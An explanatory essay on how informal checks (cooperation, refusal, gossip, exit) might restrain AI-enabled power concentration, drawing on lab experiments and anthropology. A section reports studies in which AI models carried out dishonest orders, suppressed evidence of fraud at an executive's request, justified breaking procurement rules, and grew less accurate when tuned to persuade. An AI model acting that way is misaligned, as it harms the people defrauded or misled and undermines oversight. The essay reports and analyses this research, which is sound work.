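*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a Forethought newsletter essay published on 26 November, gives a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

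The figure depends on both assumptions holding. A reader who gives that an even chance would put the contribution of these routes at about 12 per cent. The estimate leaves out AI takeover, which is the danger if AI does not obey anyone, and rule by a few hundred people, which many of those worried about power concentration would count. The numbers are best read as one informed person's ranking of the dangers, because the author says the ranges are wide and the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model that itself uses gut estimates.

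| Route | What the estimate says |
|---|---|
| All routes to control by fewer than 25 people | About 23% |
| Routes led only by the head of an AI company | About 8% |
| Routes that involve a head of government | More than half of the total risk |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | The other of the two largest |

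The estimates for the company routes are small mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Officials can use a formal check, such as a court order or a licence, or rival force, such as sending soldiers to a data centre. Seeing the danger in time may depend on an informal check, such as an employee disclosing what the company is doing.

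In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this obstacle will last. The leading American companies have stayed within a few months of one another, so a government can turn to other suppliers, but AI that speeds up AI research could let one company pull ahead. Cotra also expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI. A government might then hesitate to raid the company whose AI defends it.

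In the autocracy route, the obstacle is the force of rival democracies, which have to stay ahead or at least stay able to defend themselves. Citizens of the autocracy might slow it by leaving, leaking information or refusing to work, but a ruler who has automated their jobs has less to fear from them. Citizens of the democracies could not punish a foreign ruler by voting or striking at home.

The alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company is a harder case for formal checks, because it puts the government on the same side as the company it was supposed to restrain. Courts and legislatures could still object, but the leader might ignore them and govern with the company's systems. Government and company staff would be among the first to know about the plan. They could warn the public and refuse to build or operate what the plan needs, though refusing would matter only if they still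 did enough of the work.

That makes informal checks most useful where a formal check now helps those it was meant to restrain, with a supporting role elsewhere. If the author's ranking is roughly right, a programme that only helps people watch AI companies would miss most of the risk. People would also need ways to learn what their head of government has agreed with those companies, and to object before the agreement removes their ability to do so.

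## Laboratory experiments on cooperation, refusal and persuasion

Informal checks work only if people will make sacrifices to punish cheats, join a refusal when they expect others to join, and refuse dishonest orders. Economists and psychologists have tested all of these behaviors by paying volunteers to play small games, and have recently put AI systems in some of the same roles.

### Talk and fines among equals

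In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people keep promises that no outsider enforces. Players in groups of eight each divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared one. The shared investment paid well at first, but its returns fell as the group put more into it, much as a fishery yields less when too many boats go out. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine a member, and some could talk once and then fine one another.

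When each player had 25 tokens, groups that could neither talk nor fine each other earned 21 per cent of what the shared investment could have added to their income. Fines without talk raised this to 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent was left after subtracting the fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that talked once and chose their own system of fines kept about 90 per cent. They rarely fined anyone, because nearly everyone did what the group had agreed.

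Ostrom and other researchers later ran a version in which players steered figures around a screen to harvest tokens. The press release summarized the result in its headline, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Talk seems to work better when people can see whether the others keep their word. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, found that groups allowed to talk had more trouble making effective rules when they knew less about one another's actions. But in the first round, better-informed players used up the resource faster.

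Ostrom's groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds, so even a selfish player had reason to cooperate. Fehr and Gächter removed that reason in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999). They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens. If one student kept everything and the other three gave everything, that student earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

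Everyone played ten rounds in which they could punish and ten in which they could not, and they knew when each set would end. To punish, a player assigned points after seeing what the others had contributed. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings in that round. The punisher paid from 1 token for a single point to 30 for ten. Some groups kept the same members throughout, while others changed members at random after every round. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

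| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of students contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. A purely selfish player would never have paid to punish anyone in that round, so students who expected the others to be selfish would have had nothing to fear. In fact, students in those groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

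Fehr and Gächter later repeated the game with players who knew they would never meet again. Sigmund (2007) points out in a review that punishing a cheat in that version may reform the cheat, but only strangers will benefit. This matters for informal checks because people who join a boycott or strike also make sacrifices, and many gain nothing personally. The experiments suggest that anger at a cheat often makes people willing to pay to punish them.

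### Punishing the wrong people

In the rounds with punishment, the students in Zurich saw exactly what each member had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, added errors to this information. They had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a student either kept 20 tokens or gave them all to the group, and each contribution paid every member 10 tokens. Everyone earned 20 if nobody gave and 30 if everybody did. In half the sessions, a contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the public record as a refusal to contribute.

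Even with such a small error rate, if all three members of a group contributed in every round, the record would wrongly show someone as not contributing about 15 times in 50 rounds. Ambrus and Greiner also varied how much damage a punisher could do for each token spent.

| Damage per token spent | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, faulty record | Earnings, faulty record |
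|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 tokens | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 tokens | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Punishment raised contributions in every case, but when the record was faulty, players spent much of the gain on punishing each other. Students who were punished despite having contributed were less likely to contribute in the next round. The harshest punishment restored cooperation and brought earnings back to roughly those of groups without punishment.

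Ambrus and Greiner write in their summary that ordinary punishment "significantly" lowers earnings when the record is faulty. That is too strong for the drop from 22.0 to 19.1, because their direct comparison of group averages gave a p-value of 0.319. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. There is better evidence that mistakes in the record make ordinary punishment less worthwhile, since the fall from 23.7 to 19.1 has a p-value of 0.024. Either way, the result fits the earlier warning that fast but unreliable reports can undermine cooperation.

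One remedy is to make people agree before they punish. In a later experiment, Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, let groups vote on punishment. Cooperation and earnings rose whether or not the record of contributions was accurate, apparently because the vote stopped individuals from punishing members who had contributed. Since a vote on penalties is itself a small institution, this result partly supports making informal checks more formal.

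People also punish cooperators on purpose. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, using the same instructions and 20 tokens. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. Students in every city punished those who gave less than they did, and in some cities they punished those who gave as much or more just as harshly.

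| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Adding punishment clearly raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no reliable difference in the other five. How much a city's students contributed without punishment was a poor predictor of how they would respond to it. Students in Melbourne, for example, were the least cooperative of all without punishment but fairly cooperative with it. The amount of punishment aimed at cooperators was a much better predictor. Revenge explains some of that punishment, because students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, although they did not know who had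 punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues then compared the cities with national data. Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They concluded that informal punishment complements good courts and police rather than replacing them. This weakens the hope that informal checks will take over once formal ones have failed. But the evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, and habits of cooperation might survive for some time after a country loses its independent courts.

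### Knowing that the others know

Common knowledge should help people act together, according to Chwe's models and the example of the 100 officials. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014) with a game for pairs of online participants, in which one played a butcher and the other a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs together, which paid more but only if the partner made the same choice.

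The payoffs stayed the same while the players' knowledge of them changed. Some players learned that cooperation would pay, but not what their partner knew. Others learned from messages that their partner knew too, or that their partner knew that they knew. In the final condition, a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to everyone. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette, in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), that about 15 per cent tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50 per cent with "shared" knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge.

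Cooperation succeeds only if both partners attempt it. If they choose independently, both do so about 2 per cent of the time at the lowest level, 25 per cent at the middle level and 72 per cent after the announcement.

The label "shared" can mislead here, because players in the middle group knew something about their partner's knowledge as well as the fact itself. Officials who each read the same newspaper alone at home are closer to the 15 per cent case.

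It is unclear how people recognise common knowledge, because nobody can think through an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, described fictional events to volunteers and asked what the characters knew about one another. When two neighbours saw a car crash in each other's presence, the volunteers were 88 per cent certain that the neighbours knew about the crash. Their certainty was still 73 per cent for beliefs nested six levels deep. The volunteers seem to rely on a simple feeling that an event was public.

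That feeling is sometimes wrong. In one scene, only one neighbour knew that the other had learned of the crash, yet the volunteers said in 23 per cent of cases that beliefs of any depth would be justified. When the crash was public, they said so in just 63 per cent of cases. Someone planning to refuse could make the same mistakes, by assuming that colleagues know what she has only heard in private, or by doubting them after a public announcement. The volunteers were judging strangers in a story and risked nothing. Field experiments on protest, where people do take risks, give more mixed results.

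### Who carries out a dishonest order

Replacing subordinates with AI frees a ruler from informal checks most if the AI refuses dishonest orders less often than people do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In their main task, participants earned 1 cent for reporting a die roll of one, 2 cents for a two and so on up to 6 cents, over ten rolls, so anyone could earn more by lying. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. Then 975 other people acted as agents, with a bonus for following the instructions. AI models received the same kind of instructions.

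People and machines almost always followed honest instructions. For requests to cheat outright, compliance was 42 per cent among the human agents and 93 per cent for the AI model GPT-4, according to a release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work. Swapping the instructions, so that people received those written for machines and vice versa, made no important difference.

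The researchers repeated the test with a tax game. Players earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. People carried out 26 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent.

In the earlier example, an unlawful order failed if at least 40 of 100 officials refused. At the rates in the die game, 58 people would not comply, compared with 7 machines. At the rates in the tax game, the figures are 74 people and 39 machines, so the order would succeed by a single vote. (Real machines would probably not divide so evenly, because copies of one model given the same order tend to behave alike. A ministry that replaces 70 officials with one model has replaced 70 consciences with one.)

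Köbis and colleagues tried to reduce the cheating with three kinds of warning: a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting it. They put each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. Warnings usually helped, and the ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's message. But a corrupt boss would write that message himself and would have no reason to include the ban.

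Someone who wants dishonest work done may not need to order it explicitly. In two further experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, people reported die rolls themselves or delegated the job to simpler software. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to 75 per cent when they had to write explicit rules, about 50 per cent when they chose examples for the software to learn from, and 15 per cent when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A human subordinate can refuse an explicit order to cheat or show it to a journalist, but a dial setting gives her much less to refuse or expose.

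These models are now old, and later tests show that compliance depends heavily on the model. *I must delete the evidence*, a study from April 2026, gave AI agents a scenario in which a chief executive tells them to suppress evidence of fraud and violence to protect the company's profits. The study ran the scenario ten times for each model. GLM 4.7 followed the order every time, DeepSeek v3.2 nine times, and Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok-4 five times each. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused.

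With only ten runs, a model that obeyed one such order in five would still refuse all ten about 11 per cent of the time. But the models differ too much for chance to explain, so whoever picks the model largely decides whether it will refuse such orders. Köbis and colleagues found that people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

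AI can also be harder to pressure than people. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (November 2026) cast AI agents as auditors whose client's management wanted a different figure. Earlier studies found that human auditors often give in to such pressure. The AI agents, which included GPT-6 and Claude models, almost never did, and they gave in even less when offered an inducement.

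The models responded less consistently to pressure from inside the audit firm. Auditing standards treat a senior partner's comments as a legitimate part of the work, so there is no clear rule to follow. Two open-weight models followed the partner's view in either direction, and the GPT-6 and Claude models differed in how they responded to a hint of promotion. The researchers think the models apply explicit rules reliably but settle open questions in different ways. If so, an AI official might refuse a plainly illegal order but accept one that looks ambiguous, and a leader seizing power will usually have a friendly lawyer who can make an illegal order look that way.

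*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes AI agents that buy supplies for a company and are required to use certified vendors. Certain signals from the institution led the agents to treat a rule as one consideration to weigh against others, such as the money a cheaper vendor would save. The agents openly justified their violations, which would help an auditor with access to their records, as long as the person who benefits from the violations does not control those records.

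The human results need some care too, because the agents in the die game gave up only a few cents by staying honest. Human refusal is far from certain. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 26 of 40 men kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, because an experimenter told them to go on. People do add variety, since an order has to be accepted by many different people, some of them stubborn. Evidence from outside the laboratory is needed to tell whether models in ordinary use refuse their own developers or governments.

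### Persuasion and the truth

Shared knowledge also depends on people being able to tell true claims from false ones when someone is trying to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

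Using a bigger model or tailoring the arguments to the listener made relatively little difference to persuasiveness. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when given the right instructions. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or what looked like them. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

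This doesn't prove that lies persuade better than truths, since a model pressed for more evidence may run out of good evidence. Either way, the most convincing conversations are the ones a citizen has most reason to check. Training for persuasion also worked on small open-weight models, which opposition parties could run as easily as governments, so it spreads the ability to persuade without making anyone better informed.

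Other experiments used AI to make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was the same size two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

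Those results are compatible with Hackenburg's. In both cases, people changed their minds when an AI gave them plenty of specific evidence, but the people who wrote the AI's instructions had different purposes. The researchers in the conspiracy experiment wanted people to believe the truth. A ruler could use the same method to talk people out of a true belief about his own conduct.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes experiments that used an AI system, the Habermas Machine, to help people understand one another. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive questions. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system revised the top-ranked one. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the machine's statement to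 a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start.

When all the members have seen and endorsed a statement, each knows what the others will accept, knowledge that Kuran's silent majority lacks. But the members still have to trust whoever runs the mediator, because small changes of wording could move a group's agreement towards the operator's view without any member noticing. Independent groups could reduce that risk by giving the same opinions to several systems and comparing the drafts.

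### Small stakes and equal players

The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants could earn at most 60 cents by lying about ten die rolls, and Ambrus and Greiner's students took home about 29 Australian dollars. An official who refuses an order may lose her salary, her pension or her freedom. Larger stakes could also make people more likely to refuse, because those who don't mind a false die roll might refuse to help rig an election. Refusal rates in the laboratory are therefore poor predictors of refusal rates outside it, even if the gap between people and machines is real.

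A bigger difficulty is that the players were equals. In the Zurich game, a student who kept everything while the other three contributed earned 44 tokens. If the three stopped contributing, each lost 4 tokens and the cheat lost 24, more than half of his income. Few strikers have had that much leverage. If the cheat also received 1,000 tokens a round from machines that he owned, the same strike would cost him 24 tokens out of 1,044, or about 2 per cent. The three would be just as angry, well informed and willing to pay as before, but under the rules that Herrmann and colleagues used, spending 10 tokens each on fining him would take away only 90, less than a tenth of his income.

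A powerful actor could also retaliate against those who punish him. In the experiments, every player paid the same price to punish, and players usually could not see who had punished them. A powerful actor can often find out, and has the resources to punish each critic many times over. He could then adopt as policy the punishment of cooperators that Herrmann and colleagues found among students.

The sessions also lasted a couple of hours, and everyone got the same 20 tokens at the start of each round, whatever they had won or lost before. Leads therefore could not grow in the way Buterin fears. The computer delivered every fine, paid out every token and stopped the players from robbing one another, so even the games "without an outside authority" had an authority that applied the rules reliably and could not be bribed. Players could not use their early winnings to buy the software and switch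 off the others' power to punish.

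## Evidence from small communities and from history

Outside the laboratory, no computer delivers the fines, and a member who gets ahead can try to take control of the group. Anthropologists and historians have studied communities that had to deal with such people using little or no law.

### How foragers restrain would-be leaders

Nomadic hunter-gatherers seldom have rulers. Anthropologists used to explain this mainly by their way of life, since people who move camp several times a year cannot accumulate much wealth. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) argues that people tend by nature to dominate one another, and that foragers stay equal partly because the rest of the band unites against anyone who tries. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the many dominate the strongest few.

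The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert restrain a hunter's pride before he has done anything wrong. A hunter who has killed a large animal must come home, sit down quietly and say that he saw almost nothing. The people who help him carry the meat then complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see himself as a chief, and that his pride will one day make him kill somebody. The !Kung also credit the meat to the owner of the first arrow that hit the animal. Since the men often trade arrows, the best hunter may not get to hand out his own kill.

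Bands have stronger measures for people who ignore mockery. When the Arapaho of North America lost respect for one chief, they let him keep his title but ignored his orders. The Aranda of Australia sent a man away for several weeks because he had tried to take over other people's rituals. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his campaigns became close to suicidal. If a man frightens people so much that nobody dares to criticise him, the band may agree to kill him. It often asks one of his own relatives to do it, so that no family has a death to avenge.

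These practices use the same ideas as the modern proposals:

| Practice | How it works | Informal check |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | People compare what they know about someone out of his hearing | Shared knowledge and secure communication |
| Criticism and ridicule | The offender hears at once that he has gone too far, and everyone sees him hear it | Quick feedback |
| Disobedience | The leader has no way to force anyone | Leverage, which self-reliance protects |
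| Expulsion and desertion | The band can live without the offender, or his followers can live without him | Self-reliance |
| Killing | Members agree in secret and act together | Secure communication |

Foragers talk in private until they know that most of the band agrees, and only then confront the offender. This solves the problem faced by the 100 officials, none of whom wanted to be the first to refuse.

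Boehm set out much of his evidence in an earlier article, translated into Spanish as *Comportamiento igualitario y jerarquía de dominancia inversa* (Boehm 1993). He examined reports on about 200 small, self-governing societies and found good evidence on how people dealt with domineering members in 48 of them. Of these, 23 were in the Americas and nine in Africa, and most of the others were in Asia, Australia and the Pacific. In 38 of the 48, people broke off relations with someone who overstepped or removed him from leadership. Killings were reported in 11. Of about 47 reported instances of conduct that provoked punishment, 27 involved aggression or domineering leadership and only five involved stinginess.

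These figures don't show how often the methods work. Boehm looked for informative reports rather than a random sample, and he accepts that societies with open quarrels are probably overrepresented. Many anthropologists also arrived after colonial governments had made people afraid to kill a bully. The survey is good evidence that people in many parts of the world restrained their leaders on purpose, but it also contains failures. In one Greenland band, a shaman murdered several people, and the others responded by treating him with great respect. Boehm knew of no nomadic band in which such a man ruled for life, but the observers in Greenland left before they could learn the outcome.

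### Sharing water in Valencia

Nomads can walk away from a bully, but farmers would lose their fields. Farmers who share a canal also depend on whoever lives upstream, who could take all the water. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures that their users had managed themselves, some of them for centuries. She is the same Elinor Ostrom whose laboratory groups did best when they talked and chose their own fines. She first looked for particular rules that always worked and found none. The communities that lasted did tend to share eight broader features:

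1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
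7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of small groups within larger ones.

One of Ostrom's cases is the farmland around the Spanish city of Valencia, where thousands of small farmers share the water of the river Turia. Along each channel, farmers take water in a fixed order. In an ordinary season, a farmer whose turn has come may use as much as his crops need, as long as he does not waste any. If he misses his turn, he waits for the next round. The next farmer in line is usually standing nearby, with good reason to watch, and can notice within minutes if the one before him takes too long. Watching takes almost no extra effort because he had to be there anyway.

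The neighbours also rely on officials, however. The farmers on each canal elect one, who hires guards to patrol it. Every Thursday, these officials meet as the Water Tribunal outside Valencia's cathedral, where they hear accusations in public and fine offenders. Several of Ostrom's eight features involve monitors, penalties, a way of judging disputes or the consent of a government. Her work shows that ordinary people can make rules and enforce them on one another without a ruler's orders. But it gives little support to the idea that informal checks can work without formal ones, because most of the successful communities she studied had built small formal checks of their own.

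Researchers who later reviewed 91 studies of shared resources found good support for the eight features overall, though they split some of them into parts. For example, a community may know exactly who its members are and still disagree about where its forest ends. Such studies cannot fully separate cause from effect, since people who already trust one another may find it easier to agree on good rules. The features may not all be necessary. Garrido (2011), in *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este*, reexamined the irrigation communities of Valencia, Murcia, Orihuela and Alicante, all in Ostrom's sample, and concluded that some of them had lasted without all eight. He still found her theory useful for understanding how they worked.

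Valencia's farmers also restrained one another, which is easier than restraining a king. The seventh feature shows this limit, because a community needs a government that leaves it alone but has few ways to ensure this.

### Merchants' letters and the courts

Merchants who ship goods overseas cannot watch what happens to them in the way that farmers can watch their neighbours. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders employed agents in ports around the Mediterranean. An agent could sell a cargo, keep the money and blame pirates. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the traders' letters, many of which survived in the Geniza, a storeroom in a Cairo synagogue. He argued that agents stayed honest because the traders shared news of cheats, and an agent who robbed one trader lost the business of all of them. *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*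 (Klein, 2008) describes this account as a perfect example of order without law.

An example with invented numbers shows why the letters would matter. Suppose an agent earns 10 a year from the traders, could earn 4 in another job, and has a chance to steal 40. If only the victim finds out, the agent keeps the 40 and earns the same 10 a year from another trader, so the theft costs him nothing. If every trader hears about it, he loses 6 a year, and stealing pays only if he expects to work for six more years or fewer. A letter that takes two months to arrive hardly changes this, because he loses the income for the rest of his career. But the traders also have to tell true reports from false ones, or a rival could ruin an honest agent by lying about him.

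Economists have often cited the Maghribi traders as proof that reputation can replace courts. Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined the documents in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* and called that claim untenable. In their view, none of Greif's examples shows the traders acting together against a cheat, and merchants used the legal system to enforce their agreements. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, which helped keep people honest.

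Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the law played only a marginal role in long-distance trade, and accused his critics of relying on legal actions unrelated to trade. In a later reply, *The Maghribi traders*, he complained that they had referred to one legal case in nine ways and repeated it 13 times in 16 footnotes.

If Greif is right about the footnotes, lawsuits were rarer than his critics suggest. But agents may still have stayed honest for fear of a court that merchants hardly ever used. Both sides agree that reputation helped keep agents honest, but they disagree about whether it could have done so alone. The Maghribis are therefore good evidence that news of cheating helps, but weak evidence that it would be enough if courts failed.

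### Room to leave

Traders could drop a dishonest agent because there were others to hire, but people can leave a bad ruler only if they have somewhere to go. The political scientist and anthropologist James Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* that many of the hill peoples of South-East Asia, whom Buterin uses as a model, descended from people who had fled taxes, forced labour and military service in the valley kingdoms.

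According to Scott, a king needs people who live close together and grow grain that he can count and take. Rice in a flooded field ripens at a predictable time, so a tax collector knows when and where to come. Hill farmers moved their fields every few years and grew root crops that could stay in the ground until needed, which made their harvests hard to tax. Scott thought they had chosen this way of life partly because it made them hard to rule.

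Historians have questioned how much of this was a choice. Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010) sets out the objections of Victor Lieberman, a historian of the region. Lieberman found little documentary evidence that large numbers of people fled to the hills, except perhaps in central Vietnam. He also thought Scott made errors because he used few Burmese-language sources. For instance, Scott put literacy in the region below 1 per cent, while Lieberman documented about 50 per cent for Burma in 1800.

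Borneo is a more serious problem for Scott, because its highland peoples also moved their fields and spoke many languages but had no predatory kingdom next door to escape from. These traits may simply suit life in the hills. Mountains may also lack states because few people live there. *Do mountains kill states?* notes that the historian Fernand Braudel explained the stateless highlands of the Mediterranean this way. Lieberman accepts that dealings with the valley kingdoms shaped hill societies. The strongest remaining part of Scott's argument is that scattered people with crops that are hard to tax are difficult to rule, whatever brought them to the hills.

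In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that states arose where people defeated in war could not leave. He compared the Amazon forest with the narrow valleys of coastal Peru. Amazon villages were usually at least 10 or 15 miles apart, and one that lost a war could move elsewhere in the forest and farm about as well as before. In Peru, the desert, the mountains, the sea and the neighbours blocked every way out, so the losers had to stay and pay tribute. The winners grew into chiefdoms, then kingdoms and finally an empire. In terms of the bargaining example, a defeated Amazon village had a fallback option nearly as good as what it already had, while a Peruvian village had almost none.

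Carneiro admitted that he had inferred much of the Peruvian story, and he later weakened the theory. In *The Circumscription Theory* (2012), he conceded that the Olmec and the Maya, in what are now Mexico and northern Central America, had formed complex chiefdoms, if not full states, without such barriers around them. He concluded that enclosed land speeds up conquest but isn't necessary for it. *Early State Formation* rejects the theory completely and argues that the enclosed areas exist only in Carneiro's mind.

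Carneiro's revised view suggests that room to leave delays conquest but does not rule it out. People also have far less room to leave today, because states claim almost all habitable land. A community that wants to be self-reliant usually has to do so where it already is, where the government or company it hopes to do without can watch it. Its equipment may not help it hide. Solar panels are more like a rice field than a buried root crop, because they stay in one place and anyone with a satellite photograph can count them.

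### Feuds, conformity and hidden elites

Informal checks can get people killed. Boehm reports that killings are frequent among foragers, mostly because men fight over women. Nobody has the authority to stop a heated quarrel, and people have died trying to make peace. Killing a bully can also go wrong. When some !Kung attacked a dangerous killer in broad daylight, they did it so clumsily that there were other casualties. If a court takes a murderer away, his neighbours don't have to attack him themselves or face revenge for doing so.

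The equality that foragers defend is often mainly equality among men. A man who would never dare to order his neighbour about may still do so to his wife and children. Boehm thinks this daily experience of authority helps to keep people alert to domination outside the home, but that alertness does little for the women and children living under it. An informal check protects the people who belong to the coalition and may not protect anyone else.

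The methods that stop a tyrant can also stop anyone who stands out. The Tiv of Nigeria feared prominent men and tried to bring them down to their own level, even those who had helped their relatives. A Tiv who became too successful risked being accused of witchcraft. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the Tiv as an example of what they call the "cage of norms". They argue that customs which prevent anyone from becoming a ruler can also control how people work, trade and marry, so a society without a despot may still allow its members very little freedom. It is hard to limit these customs to future despots, because neighbours cannot easily tell a future despot from someone with a good business idea. The !Kung, for example, mock a successful hunter before they know whether he will try to dominate others.

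Groups that refuse to have leaders may end up with hidden ones. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, the political scientist Jo Freeman (1972) described this in the American women's liberation movement, in which she was active. Many of its groups had no officers and no rules for making decisions. Friends who talked between meetings made the decisions, often without meaning to shut anyone out. In the early days, being married to a man in the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s, helped a woman gain influence because such men had mailing lists and printing presses. Women with full-time jobs seldom had enough time for the friendships that would have given them a say.

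Freeman saw that the insiders were hard to remove because nobody had appointed them, so they held no office that the group could vote them out of. She wanted formal checks inside the movement. She proposed that groups should choose people for specific tasks, make them answer to the members, rotate the jobs, and share information and equipment widely. A 1984 reprint of *The tyranny of structurelessness* includes a reply by Cathy Levine, who feared a return to the stifling bureaucracy of earlier movements.

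Freeman wrote from personal experience and did not count how many groups had this problem. But Chwe's work on cliques gives a reason to expect the problem, because the closeness that makes a clique a good starting point for resistance also helps it run a meeting from behind the scenes.

### Larger groups

Freeman did think that groups without formal structure could work if they had a single narrow task, a small number of similar members, constant communication, and skills that several members shared so that nobody was indispensable. She put the limit at about five people, or 10 to 15 if the group consisted of smaller teams with overlapping members.

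Forager communities are larger, but still tiny by modern standards. Boehm observes that independent communities without strong leaders often split once they reach a few hundred people. He suspects that their dislike of authority keeps them small, and that being small helps them unite against a bully before rival factions can form.

Informal checks are harder to sustain in large groups partly because people can't all know one another. A band of 40 people contains 780 pairs, so each member can know all the others and hear several opinions of each. A town of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs. Most of its people will never meet, so they have to judge one another and their leaders by reports from strangers, and somebody has to check those reports. A newspaper or court that does this can become a target for capture, whereas nobody can capture the gossip of a whole band.

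Some of the methods work in larger groups if people can divide those groups into smaller ones. In Valencia, thousands of farmers share the river, but the farmer next in line only has to watch one neighbour, and elected officials deal with disputes that neighbours cannot settle. Boehm mentions tribes in which thousands of people unite under one leadership during a conflict and separate again afterwards. News of cheating can also travel a long way, as it did among the Maghribis, if the people who receive it know the sender and expect to do business with him again, unlike ten million strangers who hear a rumour about a minister.

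The unanimous disapproval that makes ostracism so painful is much harder to reproduce in a large country. An arrogant man in a band of 40 may find that nobody will speak to him, but a leader despised by 90 per cent of a country of 40 million can still draw staff and friends from the other four million.

### Stronger rulers

Differences in strength are a bigger obstacle than numbers. Hadza men in Tanzania hunt with lethal weapons, and any of them can kill the strongest man in camp while he sleeps. A forager leader usually has no guards and does not control anyone's food, so he has only his followers' goodwill to rely on. Foragers keep a leader weak by acting early, and their success is little evidence of whether ridicule and gossip could bring down someone who has already become strong. A few foraging peoples who settled in one place, such as the Kwakiutl of North America's Pacific coast and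 the Calusa of Florida, became hierarchical.

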